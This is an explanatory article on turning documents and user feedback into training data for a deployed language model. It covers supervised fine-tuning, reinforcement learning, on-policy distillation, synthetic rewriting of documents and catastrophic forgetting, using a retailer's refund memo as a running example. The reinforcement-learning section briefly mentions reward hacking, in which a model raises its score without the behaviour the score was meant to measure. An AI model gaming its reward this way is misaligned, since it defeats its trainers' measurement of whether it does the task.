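# Turning documents and user interactions into training data for a deployed language model: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

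## What changes when a deployed model learns, and the three training methods

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how probable each possible next token is. Developers do most of this adjusting in pretraining, when they train the network to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and hold a conversation. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, places another stage between the two to teach domain knowledge, such as code, medical databases or a company's internal documents.

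A deployed model is a set of trained weights that a company runs to answer users' prompts. It processes new documents and produces new conversations every day, but these don't change its weights until someone turns them into training data. Three methods are used for most of this training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given text. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the model's own responses more or less likely according to a score. On-policy distillation has the model write a response, then trains its token probabilities to be closer to those a teacher model gives on the same text.

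### Why the weights stay fixed

A company could update its model after every conversation, but most do not. Anthropic tells customers that Claude models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change, so developers can rely on stable performance. Its newer model names carry no date, but Anthropic says each still refers to one fixed snapshot rather than the latest version.

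A conversation with such a model therefore doesn't change it. The text can still be logged and used to train a later model, if the rules on data allow. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists three cases in which consumer chats may be used: the user has allowed it, a safety review has flagged the conversation, or the user has otherwise opted in.

Testing is another reason to leave the weights unchanged. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating compressed models after release, argues that the main drawback of continual learning is lost certification, not computing time. A deployed model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests and red-team reviews (in which people attack it to find its failures), all of which apply to one exact set of weights. Once the weights change, these reports describe a model that is no longer in use. This seems right, but it is a stronger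 argument against frequent updates than against updating at all, since a developer who retrains twice a year can repeat the tests each time.

### A document in the prompt and a document in the weights

An invented example will serve for the rest of the section. A retailer sends round a memo: refunds above 500 euros need the approval of the regional manager. A customer asks the retailer's assistant, a deployed model, who has to approve a refund of 620 euros. The assistant has so far written "That needs approval from the", and these are its probabilities for the next word, counting each word as one token:

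| Next word | Without the memo | With the memo in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| regional | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| store | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| anything else | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The two columns use the same weights with different inputs, so if the retailer removes the memo from the prompt, the old probabilities return. Retrieval systems automate the pasting by searching a store of documents and adding to each prompt the ones most likely to be relevant. This works as long as the search finds the memo, but it uses prompt space and computation on every question. Training aims to move the probabilities in the left column permanently toward those in the right, so that the assistant answers "regional" without the memo. Training is slower than adding the memo to the prompt and harder to undo, and it can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

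When information moves from a model's prompt into its weights, how much the model can still recall depends heavily on the form of the training text. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which the model had never seen. An answer counted only if every detail was correct. The model scored 91% with the right article in its prompt, 9% after next-token training on the articles, and 80% after supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs about them. The 91% overstates what a real search would achieve, since the experimenters always supplied the right article and a search would sometimes miss it. The question-answer pairs also contained about five times as much text as the articles, so format may not explain the whole gap between 9% and 80%. Still, next-token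 training on a document is clearly a poor substitute for having the document in the prompt.

### Whose text the model trains on

The three methods are easier to compare if one treats the model as a policy: a rule that gives a probability to each next token, given the text so far. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, write the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

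π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The prompt plus the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. A rollout is a response, or sequence of actions, that the model generates during training. Training is on-policy when it uses rollouts from the current model, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else, such as a human writer, a stronger model or an older version of the same model.

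People use "on-policy" loosely. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* notes that, strictly, on-policy data must come from the exact current version of the model, but much of the literature on preference training also counts text the same model generated before fine-tuning began. In the strict sense, conversations logged from a deployed model stop being on-policy as soon as training changes its weights. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) adds that rescoring the old text doesn't make it on-policy, because the text still reflects what an earlier version of the model would have written.

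The source of the text matters because each token depends on the tokens before it. A model trained only on expert answers sees only the situations experts get into. Once it makes a mistake no expert would make, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, and the errors can compound. Song and Zheng cite the classical imitation-learning result that a small error rate ε on the expert's own states can, in the worst case, grow into a total error of order εT² over T steps. Doubling the length of an answer can therefore quadruple the total error. However, as Zhao and colleagues point out, off-policy text has the advantage that it can show the model behaviour the model would not yet reliably produce. If the assistant gave "regional" a probability of one in a million, no practical number of rollouts would contain it.

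### Supervised fine-tuning

Someone first writes the answer the model ought to give: "That needs approval from the regional manager." The loss is the negative log-likelihood of that text, which means the sum, over its tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave each one:

loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

The assistant assigns the word "regional" a probability of 0.05, so the loss at that word is −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.11. A gradient step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so low-probability tokens affect the update most. Researchers call the signal dense because every token in the target contributes to it. Continued pretraining applies the same loss to plain documents, using the document's own words as the targets.

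The formula includes no check on whether the target is true. If the writer had put "store", the same arithmetic would have made "store" more likely, so the text itself has to be written carefully.

### Reinforcement learning

Here nobody writes an answer for the model to copy. The model produces responses and something scores them: a person, a test, a rule or another model. For the memo, the retailer could write a rule that gives 1 to a response naming the regional manager and 0 to any other. The usual family of algorithms is the policy gradient, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reduces it to a product of two factors:

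change in the weights ∝ A × (the direction that makes the sampled text more likely)

A is a number that measures how good the response was. If A is positive the response becomes more likely, and if A is negative it becomes less likely. A common way to obtain it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

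Every token in a response gets the same A. The full objective also limits how much one batch can change a token's probability, and usually subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Suppose the trainer samples four responses from the assistant. Each has a 5% chance of naming the regional manager, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. In a group with exactly one right answer, that answer gets an A of +1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. In the other 81.5% of groups all four rewards are 0, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the computation spent. (Four right answers would be just as useless, though at these odds they almost never occur.)

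*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this waste by sampling extra prompts and discarding those whose responses are all right or all wrong. Added after several other changes, this step raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 42% to 50%. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports discarding 60.7% of prompt groups this way in a later run on mathematics with tool use. Another option is to keep sampling the same prompt until both a success and a failure appear. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates that this takes about 10 responses on average for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. By the same reasoning, the refund question, with a 5% success rate, would need about 20.

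Even a group of responses with mixed scores provides rather little information. Training makes each whole response more or less likely, including its polite opening, even when a single word decided the score. The score can also be a poor measure of what the trainer wanted. Training may then produce reward hacking, in which the model gets a higher score without the behaviour the score was meant to measure.

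### On-policy distillation

*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addresses the mismatch between the text a student model trains on and the text it later produces. The student generates a response, and the teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of that response, including after the student's mistakes. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher doesn't need to generate any text.

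The teacher is often a larger model, but it can be the same model with extra information in its prompt, an arrangement known as self-distillation. For the refund question this is convenient, because the right-hand column of the table above is already a teacher. Write p for the student's probabilities (without the memo) and q for the teacher's (with it). The simplest version scores only the token the student happened to sample:

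score = log q(token) − log p(token)

If the student writes "store", the score is ln(0.05 / 0.70), or −2.64. If it writes "regional", the score is ln(0.90 / 0.05), or +2.89. Thinking Machines use this score as A in an ordinary policy-gradient program, and report that this can take one line of code if the program already has a penalty for drift. Each token gets its own score immediately, so a trainer can also use unfinished rollouts.

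Averaged over what the student writes, and with the sign reversed, the score is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Averaging over the teacher's probabilities instead gives the forward KL divergence:

reverse KL = Σ p × log(p / q) = 2.11 nats

forward KL = Σ q × log(q / p) = 2.39 nats

Both sums run over all possible next tokens, and both are zero when the student and teacher agree. The negative of a single sampled score is a noisy estimate of the reverse KL at that position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased.

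Forward KL is large where the teacher gives a token high probability and the student gives it little, so the student has to cover everything the teacher might write. With reverse KL, the penalty comes from putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, so the student can keep it low by producing one good option and dropping the rest. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the task and that reverse KL tended to produce less varied text. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from reverse KL but got their best results with forward KL.

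One possible reason appears in the refund example. A penalty on "store" makes that token less likely without indicating what should replace it. Song and Zheng explain that penalising one token raises the other tokens' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) in proportion to the probabilities those tokens already have. So when the student samples "store" and is penalised, the logit of "anything else", at 0.25, rises five times as much as that of "regional", at 0.05. Sampling "regional" corrects this, but the student does so only one time in twenty. Comparing the full distributions at each position removes the need to sample "regional", and forward KL in particular strongly raises the probability of tokens the teacher favours.

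### The three methods side by side

Thinking Machines sorts the methods by where the text comes from and how often it is scored. The last column, added here for the refund example, shows the average direction in which a small step moves the logits of "regional", "store" and "anything else", in that order.

| Method | Who generates the text | How often it gets a score | Average push in the example |
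|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | someone else (off-policy) | every token (dense) | +0.95, −0.70, −0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | the model (on-policy) | once per response (sparse) | +0.05, −0.04, −0.01 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | the model (on-policy) | every token (dense) | +0.25, −0.37, +0.12 |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | the model (on-policy) | every token (dense) | +0.85, −0.65, −0.20 |

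The RL row uses the plain reward of 1 or 0, before GRPO's rescaling. Each method has its own step size, so the pattern within a row matters more than the absolute size of its numbers. The RL update is in the right direction but small, because the model rarely gives the rewarded answer. Reverse KL at first even raises "anything else", although the teacher gives it a lower probability than the model does, because the model's probability for "store" is much further above the teacher's.

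The difference in density has a large effect in practice. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, and Thinking Machines estimated that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation overall. The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because RL had to discover the behaviour that distillation then copied. Distillation is an attractive way to save computation, but only when a good teacher already exists. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes several leading developers, including DeepSeek and NVIDIA, that train separate specialist models and then merge them into one by on-policy distillation.

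Dense scores measure how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not whether its answer is correct. In one example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The words that began each mistaken step in its reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The final answer was also wrong but received almost no penalty, because the teacher would have predicted the same answer from the preceding text.

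Mild SFT can outperform light RL, so the table should not be read as a ranking with SFT at the bottom. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) reports results for one small model trained on school mathematics in several ways, starting from 44.8% accuracy. Mild SFT reached 51.2% and a light RL run 47.2%. An overdone SFT run fell to 42.0%, but a student that learned from this damaged model by on-policy distillation reached 46.6%. A version of distillation that matched only one next token at a time collapsed to 4%, while in the successful runs the teacher wrote short continuations from the student's text. With one model and one training set, these results are illustrations more than measurements, but they suggest that the intensity of the training and the source of the text can matter as much as the choice of loss.

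### What documents and interactions supply

The memo contains a fact, but someone has to create other material before training can start. SFT needs customer questions paired with example answers in the assistant's voice, and RL needs questions and a rule for scoring the assistant's answers. Distillation needs the least preparation because the memo can go into the teacher's prompt unchanged, but the student still needs questions to answer.

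In a conversation from before the retailer did any of this, a customer asks who can approve the refund of 620 euros, and the assistant replies that the store manager can. An hour later the customer writes back: "That's wrong. I've just been to the store manager and she isn't allowed to sign it." This feedback is valuable, and no memo could have supplied it, because it describes what happened when a person relied on something the assistant wrote. But the exchange doesn't contain the correct answer, which is the regional manager.

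That gap affects each method differently. SFT on the unedited log would train the assistant to repeat its mistake, because the log contains only the wrong answer. RL can turn the complaint into a low reward, but GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, and the customer reacted to just one. Penalizing only "store" would also shift most of the probability it loses to "anything else", for the reason given above. In on-policy distillation, a teacher with the complaint in its prompt would probably avoid "store" too, but it might not favor the correct answer.

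Documents thus provide facts without scores, while users' reactions come without a correct answer. A customer's reply such as "no, it's the regional manager" is a partial exception, because it contains both a reaction and a possible fact. But the retailer vouches for its memo, and no one vouches for the customer's claim. The customer may have misheard or may just want the refund.

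## Rewriting documents into text the model can imitate

The retailer could train its assistant on the refund memo as it stands. This kind of continued pretraining needs no preparation, but it has produced poor results beyond Shenfeld and colleagues' 9%. Yang (2026), in the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, tried it with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, from a reading-comprehension test called QuALITY. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered 39.5% of the four-choice questions correctly without seeing the articles, and scored lower after next-token training on them.

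The wrong answers can be fluent and close to the truth. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on descriptions of 24 fictitious companies and then asked it who had founded one of them. The model named Emily Carter, a former graphic designer, but in the training text the founder is Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher. The model had learned what a founder's biography looks like, but it got the surname and previous job wrong.

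### One wording and one direction

Next-token training on the memo makes "regional manager" more likely after the words "refunds above 500 euros need the approval of the". A customer who asks who can sign off on 620 euros uses different words. More passes over the memo mostly strengthen the link to the original wording. In the fictitious-company experiment, the loss on held-out questions reached its lowest point within seven passes and then rose sharply.

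Well-known facts escape this problem because the web repeats them in many forms. Yang cites Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) for the finding that a model may need thousands of examples to learn a fact. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, cite the same work for the remedy, paraphrasing, which lets a trainer repeat the content many times with less overfitting to the words. In their test, repeated training on the original Wikipedia articles that contain the answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on 3,449 obscure questions only from 7.4% to 15.9%.

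The order of information in a document matters as well as the wording. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces this to left-to-right training, where the sentence trains the model to predict B after reading A but never A after B. The memo mentions the refund before the manager, so it doesn't directly train the model to answer "Which refunds does the regional manager have to approve?"

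Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested training objectives that hide words and have the model restore them. The model answered reversed questions correctly only when training had made it predict the entity that the original sentence started with. Even then, it seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If that is right, a trainer can't count on the model to reverse a fact, so the training text has to state it in both directions.

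### From a source to a synthetic corpus

The usual remedy is to have a language model add the missing variety by rewriting the source. Trainers split the source into pieces that fit in a prompt, have the model rewrite each piece many times, check a sample of the output, and train on the result with the ordinary next-token loss. The model that does the rewriting can be a stronger model or the same one being trained. Trainers often mix in some general text to protect other abilities; Lin and colleagues used 10%.

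The methods differ mainly in what the generator writes. A paraphrase of the memo might be "The regional manager must approve any refund of more than 500 euros", which also happens to reverse the order. A question-answer pair might be "Who approves a refund of 620 euros? The regional manager." A pair like this is closest to what customers will type, but it covers only the fact in its question.

In Yang's method, EntiGraph, the generator first lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then describes how particular pairs and triples of them are related in that document. Twenty entities form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so even a short document can supply many different prompts.

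Yang explains the benefit with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose one sentence connects A with B, another connects B with C, and a language model learns only the connections it has read. Training on the source will never teach it how A relates to C, but EntiGraph can follow the chain and write that connection out. After t generated passages, the share of connections the model knows is roughly

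known(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of connections that the source states outright, and C depends on how many more a reader could reach by chaining those together. The sum runs over groups of connections, where μ(k) is the size of group k and aₖ is the chance that one more passage covers a given connection in it. The curve rises linearly, then logarithmically in t, then flattens. It fits Yang's measured accuracy well up to 455 million tokens, although a formula with this many adjustable parts could fit many curves. The more useful prediction is that accuracy has a ceiling, because rewriting can spell out what a document implies but can't add information that the document neither states nor implies.

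In Active Reading, from Lin and colleagues at Meta, the generator first proposes study strategies for each document, such as a timeline for a historical period, and then applies each one. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead wrote seven prompts to use on every document. These produce, in equal amounts, key concepts, a mind map, implications, demanding question-answer pairs, a case study, a teacher's explanation and a discussion between two readers.

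### How the methods compare

Tang and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison on 200 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Qwen2.5-7B both wrote the training text and trained on it. Each method in the SQuAD column below used 120 million training tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the passages. At that ratio, a 150-token memo would become 600,000 tokens of training text, roughly the length of five novels. The model then answered 974 questions without seeing the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SQuAD and two other tests.

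| Training text | SQuAD | QuALITY | MultiHop-RAG (Qwen) | MultiHop-RAG (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 39.3 | 60.9 | 73.2 |
| Paraphrases | 86.9 | – | – | – |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.6 | 52.3 | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Active Reading | 90.3 | 51.8 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| SPA | 91.3 | 57.0 | 86.6 | 88.4 |

With the right passage in its prompt, the untrained model scored 91.4% on SQuAD, only one more correct answer than the SPA-trained model gave from memory. Training therefore closed almost the entire gap on this test. SPA's lead over Active Reading is ten questions out of 974, which could easily be chance. Training on paraphrases reached 86.9%, so with enough text, the simplest prompt captures most of the gain. More text also brings diminishing returns, since SPA already reached 87.7% with 22 million tokens.

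Lin and colleagues found much larger differences. On their obscure Wikipedia questions, with about 4 billion generated words per method, models trained on paraphrases scored 25.7%, those trained on question-answer pairs 47.9%, and those trained with Active Reading 63.3%. The source material probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Thousands of rewrites will cover everything in a SQuAD passage, which is a single paragraph. Whole articles contain far more, and adding paraphrases of them stopped helping early. The choice of prompt therefore seems to matter most for long documents and obscure facts.

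The QuALITY column supports that interpretation, since its articles average about 5,000 tokens. SPA and EntiGraph scored nearly the same at 455 million tokens, but SPA's generator cost about a fiftieth as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo, which generated EntiGraph's text. Active Reading scored slightly lower than plain question-answer pairs. When Tang and colleagues tested Active Reading's self-chosen strategies one at a time on five articles, many made the model score lower than it had before training. On MultiHop-RAG, where questions require facts from several articles, SPA scored highest with only 15 million tokens.

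Scores on QuALITY are near 57%, compared with 91% on SQuAD, partly because the model's reading ability limits them. Yang gave Llama 3 8B a good search system over the articles, without training it on them, and it scored 60.4%. EntiGraph training alone delivered about 80% of the improvement that search did, and the two together scored 62.6%. Training falls further behind access to the documents on questions that need calculation or inference. On the full FinanceBench, a test about company filings, Active Reading scored 26.8%, against 44.4% for the same base model with the filings in its prompt.

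Perfecting the prompts isn't worth much time. Tang and colleagues removed SPA's prompts one after another while holding the total at 22 million tokens, and accuracy moved up and down between 85.0% and 88.2%. The best score came from two prompts, but that pair did slightly worse than the full seven on QuALITY. These differences look more like noise than evidence for a particular set of prompts.

The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger generator helps. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with an 8-billion-parameter model lowered EntiGraph's results but not the rate at which they improved. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter learner did better on text it had written itself (66.3%) than on text from a 70-billion-parameter model (62.3%). Lin and colleagues suggest that text close to what the learner already understands is easier to absorb. SPA gained about three points from a stronger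 generator at a small budget.

### Getting by with less generated text

A company may not want to pay for 4,000 rewrites of everything it owns, or may not be allowed to send its documents to an outside generator. Pulivarthi and colleagues, at IBM, create variety by damaging the input. Their method, KItCAT, replaces a random 10% to 30% of the tokens the model reads but leaves the targets alone. The model might see "refunds above 500 guitar need the approval seven the" and still have to predict "regional". The loss is

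loss = −Σ log π(sₜ | damaged version of s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

The damage changes on every pass, so the model almost never sees the same input twice and can't lean on one exact run of words. Here are the results for the fictitious companies, whose descriptions come to 85,000 tokens:

| Training on the companies | Computation (plain training = 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain next-token | 1.0 | 13.6% |
| KItCAT, masking tokens | 1.5 | 27.6% |
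| Paraphrases, 0.4 million tokens | 9.9 | 27.4% |
| EntiGraph text, 0.8 million tokens | 14.8 | 36.1% |
| KItCAT on the EntiGraph text | 14.8 | 53.1% |

KItCAT matched the paraphrases with about 15% of the computation, and it raised the EntiGraph result by 17 points without extra computation. But the gains depend heavily on the model. Averaged over four document sets, the best version of KItCAT improved on plain training by ten points for Mistral 7B, two for Qwen3-14B and one for Llama 2 7B. It takes little enough computation to be worth trying, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it.

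DKL, from an overlapping IBM group, tackles a different expense. A deployed assistant is usually an "instruct" model, which means a base model plus post-training, and plain documents can damage what the post-training taught. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, therefore train the base model on the documents and transfer the resulting change in weights:

new weights = instruct weights + α × (change learned by the base model)

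They use validation questions to choose α, which is between 0 and 1. During training, they give the base model the instruct model's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) so that the change fits the instruct model it is later applied to. The training text is the documents plus question-answer pairs totaling half their word count. On an IBM technical manual, accuracy without retrieval rose from 53.7% to 73.8%. PA-RAG, which trains on generated questions and answers about ten times the manual's length, reached 64.2%.

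DKL also helps when retrieval misses the right passage. In those cases, the untrained model answered 54.2% of questions correctly and the DKL model answered 79.3%. However, the method requires access to the base model, which many developers don't release, and α needs some tuning.

Scores in the KItCAT and DKL papers are not comparable. The same untrained Mistral model, tested on the same manual, scored 25.6% in one and 53.7% in the other. The two teams used different models as graders, which may account for much of the difference.

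### Faults in the text and how to find them

A generator can invent facts. Applied to the memo, SPA's "implications" prompt might well produce the plausible sentence "Store managers can approve refunds of up to 500 euros," even though the memo doesn't mention store managers. Tang and colleagues add instructions to keep to the source, with stricter wording for generators that follow instructions poorly. Yang hand-checked 150 sentences sampled from the EntiGraph text and found that 53% were subjective and that the articles supported 94% of the rest.

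That is a good rate, but if sentences average 25 tokens, 6% would still amount to several hundred thousand unsupported statements in the 455 million tokens. Isolated errors may do little harm, because each appears once while the true fact keeps recurring. A mistake that the generator makes every time is much worse, but checking a small sample will usually reveal it. Having a second model compare every passage with its source would catch more errors, but could take almost as much compute as generating the text.

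Omissions are harder to see because every sentence may be correct. Lin and colleagues had a model judge whether generated passages contained the answers to 100 test questions. Most answers had appeared after about 75 passages per document. Question-answer generation covered the most answers, although the model learned better from Active Reading. This check is practical, but it requires a list of questions that matter.

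Uneven coverage can also make a model less accurate. For one article about the risks of AI, the generator wrote three questions about a short-term risk and one about a long-term risk. Bhushan and colleagues report that models trained on such pairs tended to answer questions about long-term risks with short-term ones, even when the prompt included the right passage. On ten QuALITY articles, the untrained model scored 17.6%, two methods that rely on generated questions scored about 11%, and DKL scored 25.8%. Keeping the original documents in the training mix is a simple but partial safeguard. When DKL used questions from only the first three chapters of the manual, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on those chapters and by 2.7 points on the other two.

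Repetition is the easiest fault to measure, because repetitive text shrinks more in a file compressor. In the SQuAD experiment, the question-answer pairs shrank to about a ninth of their size, the paraphrases to a fifth, and the SPA and Active Reading text to a little under a quarter. Less repetitive text is not always better for training. The question-answer pairs were more repetitive than the paraphrases but taught the model more. Yang found that paraphrases and EntiGraph text shared similarly few four-word sequences with the source, yet EntiGraph kept improving with scale while paraphrasing lagged. Rewording the facts helps, but text that makes the model use them in new ways seems to help more.

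Researchers have studied outdated and contradictory documents much less. The experiments above use fixed collections, and Tang and colleagues list rapidly changing knowledge among the cases they did not cover. Suppose, for example, that an older memo set the limit at 300 euros. A generator that sees one document at a time will rewrite both memos faithfully, thousands of times each, and every sentence will pass a check against its own source. Someone has to find the conflict before generation, by comparing dates and versions or by searching for documents that answer the same question differently. This takes staff time, but finding the conflict afterwards means paying for the generation and training again.

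The last fault inflates the score without improving the model. If the generated questions resemble the test, a high score may show only that the model practised on similar questions. In one version of Active Reading, the generator is told what kind of test to expect and imagines likely questions first. This version scored 66.3% on the Wikipedia questions, against 63.3% without the hint, but did worse on FinanceBench's information questions (61.5% against 66.2%). Knowing the format therefore doesn't reliably help, and it is a less serious problem than seeing the test's actual wording. To rule out the latter, a trainer can search the generated text for long word sequences from the test, which takes very little effort, and have a person write new questions, which takes more. Choosing prompts by their test score leaks information in a subtler way, as SPA's two-prompt set showed when it lost its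 advantage on QuALITY.

### Do unfamiliar facts make a model invent answers?

All of this assumes that a model can learn new facts without damaging its knowledge of old ones. But Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that the more unfamiliar facts a fine-tuning set contained, the more often the model made mistakes about things it had known. Later experiments confirm this effect, but suggest that the lesson many people drew from it, never to teach facts by fine-tuning, is too broad.

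Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with short questions and answers covering 8,000 facts that the model could already recall and 8,000 that it could not. They tested the model on other facts it could recall before training. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. With only familiar facts in the training set, accuracy stayed near 96%. The paper counts a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right as a "hallucination", so the experiment measures a kind of forgetting. It is weaker evidence about whether the model makes up answers to questions it never could answer.

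The fall turned out to be largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues took a snapshot of the model after one pass over the familiar facts, then added a penalty to the loss for moving away from the snapshot's token probabilities:

loss = next-token loss + λ × KL(snapshot ‖ model)

They call this self-distillation, although the snapshot has no extra information to pass on. Self-distillation reduced the loss of old facts to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. This method suits a trainer who wants to teach only a format.

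Forgetting seems to depend more on what the new facts resemble than on how many there are. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places. When the names sounded like real cities, such as "Bergadena", the model began to make mistakes about real cities. When the names were random strings of characters, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. This is evidence against the idea that the model forgets because it runs out of room. It is also a problem for companies, because their new products tend to have names similar to the old ones.

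Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that training on unfamiliar facts also does more damage when every example of one kind of fact is unfamiliar. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth, and made every training example of one attribute unfamiliar. Accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, with smaller losses on other kinds. A few unfamiliar facts did far less damage when the training data also included familiar facts of the same kind. The model had begun to pay less attention to the person's name in the question, and adding a small number of familiar facts late in training largely corrected this. A retailer that trains only on 200 questions about a new refund policy is close to the case where every example is unfamiliar, and could add some questions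 about policies the assistant already knows.

Mixing in old material doesn't always prevent forgetting. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals damaged facts about earlier ones faster than the model learned the new ones, and that replaying old facts helped only partly. Lin and colleagues had more success at a much larger scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia and an equal amount of general text. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, and its scores on two broader tests of general knowledge also rose. With four passes over the data, the run came to 8 trillion tokens, far more than any retailer would use to train a model on its memos.

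## Forgetting after document training, and how lost behaviour is restored

Besides losing facts, a model trained on documents can get worse at things the documents never mention, such as following instructions or writing code. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in small neural networks in 1989. It happens because the loss on the refund memo depends only on how well the model predicts the memo's words. A gradient step changes any weight that helps with that prediction, including weights the assistant also uses for arithmetic, and the loss does not penalise any resulting harm to arithmetic.

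### Which abilities suffer

Researchers measure forgetting by running the same tests before and after training. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four post-trained models on 5,000 invented news passages. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved from 15.5% to 40.9% on questions about the news. But it fell from 80.7% to 65.8% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. It also fell from 49.9% to 24.5% on hard mathematics and from 78.7% to 69.5% on programming. Its scores on four other tests, of knowledge and reasoning, changed by less than five points.

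The three abilities that fell are the ones post-training had improved most. Across the seven tests, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 for this model, 0.94 and 0.98 for two others, and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that document training pushes a model back toward its pretrained state. One Qwen3-8B result gives this some support, since post-training had made the model worse at a set of reasoning puzzles and training on the news made it better again. However, post-training had also lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and the news training lowered that score further. Despite this exception, the pattern is still useful for deciding what to test first.

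Many studies would miss these losses. *CapTrack* (2026) compares earlier studies of forgetting and finds that most tested factual knowledge and few tested instruction following.

### The company-assistant experiment

In October 2025, Thinking Machines tested whether lost behaviour can be brought back. Their model was a close relative of the refund assistant: it had to know the company's internal documents and still behave like an assistant. The procedure was as follows:

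1. Start with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions well, and test it on IFEval and on questions about the documents.
2. Take the prompts from Tulu 3, a broad public chat dataset, and have Qwen3-8B answer them. These answers serve as background data.
3. Fine-tune Qwen3-8B on a mix of documents and background chat.
4. Give the fine-tuned model Tulu 3 prompts again, in batches of 64, and have it write four new answers to each.
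5. Update the fine-tuned model on those answers by on-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and return to step 4.

| Model | Internal questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70–30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone taught the model the most but lowered its instruction-following score by nearly half. Thinking Machines tried mixing in different proportions of chat data and found that at least 30% preserved most of the behaviour, though no mix preserved all of it. Chat answers written by Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, preserved the behaviour better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

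Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70–30 model had lost. It also raised the knowledge score from 36% to 41%, although this phase used no documents. Perhaps the model had already stored some facts from the documents and had become worse at answering questions about them, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

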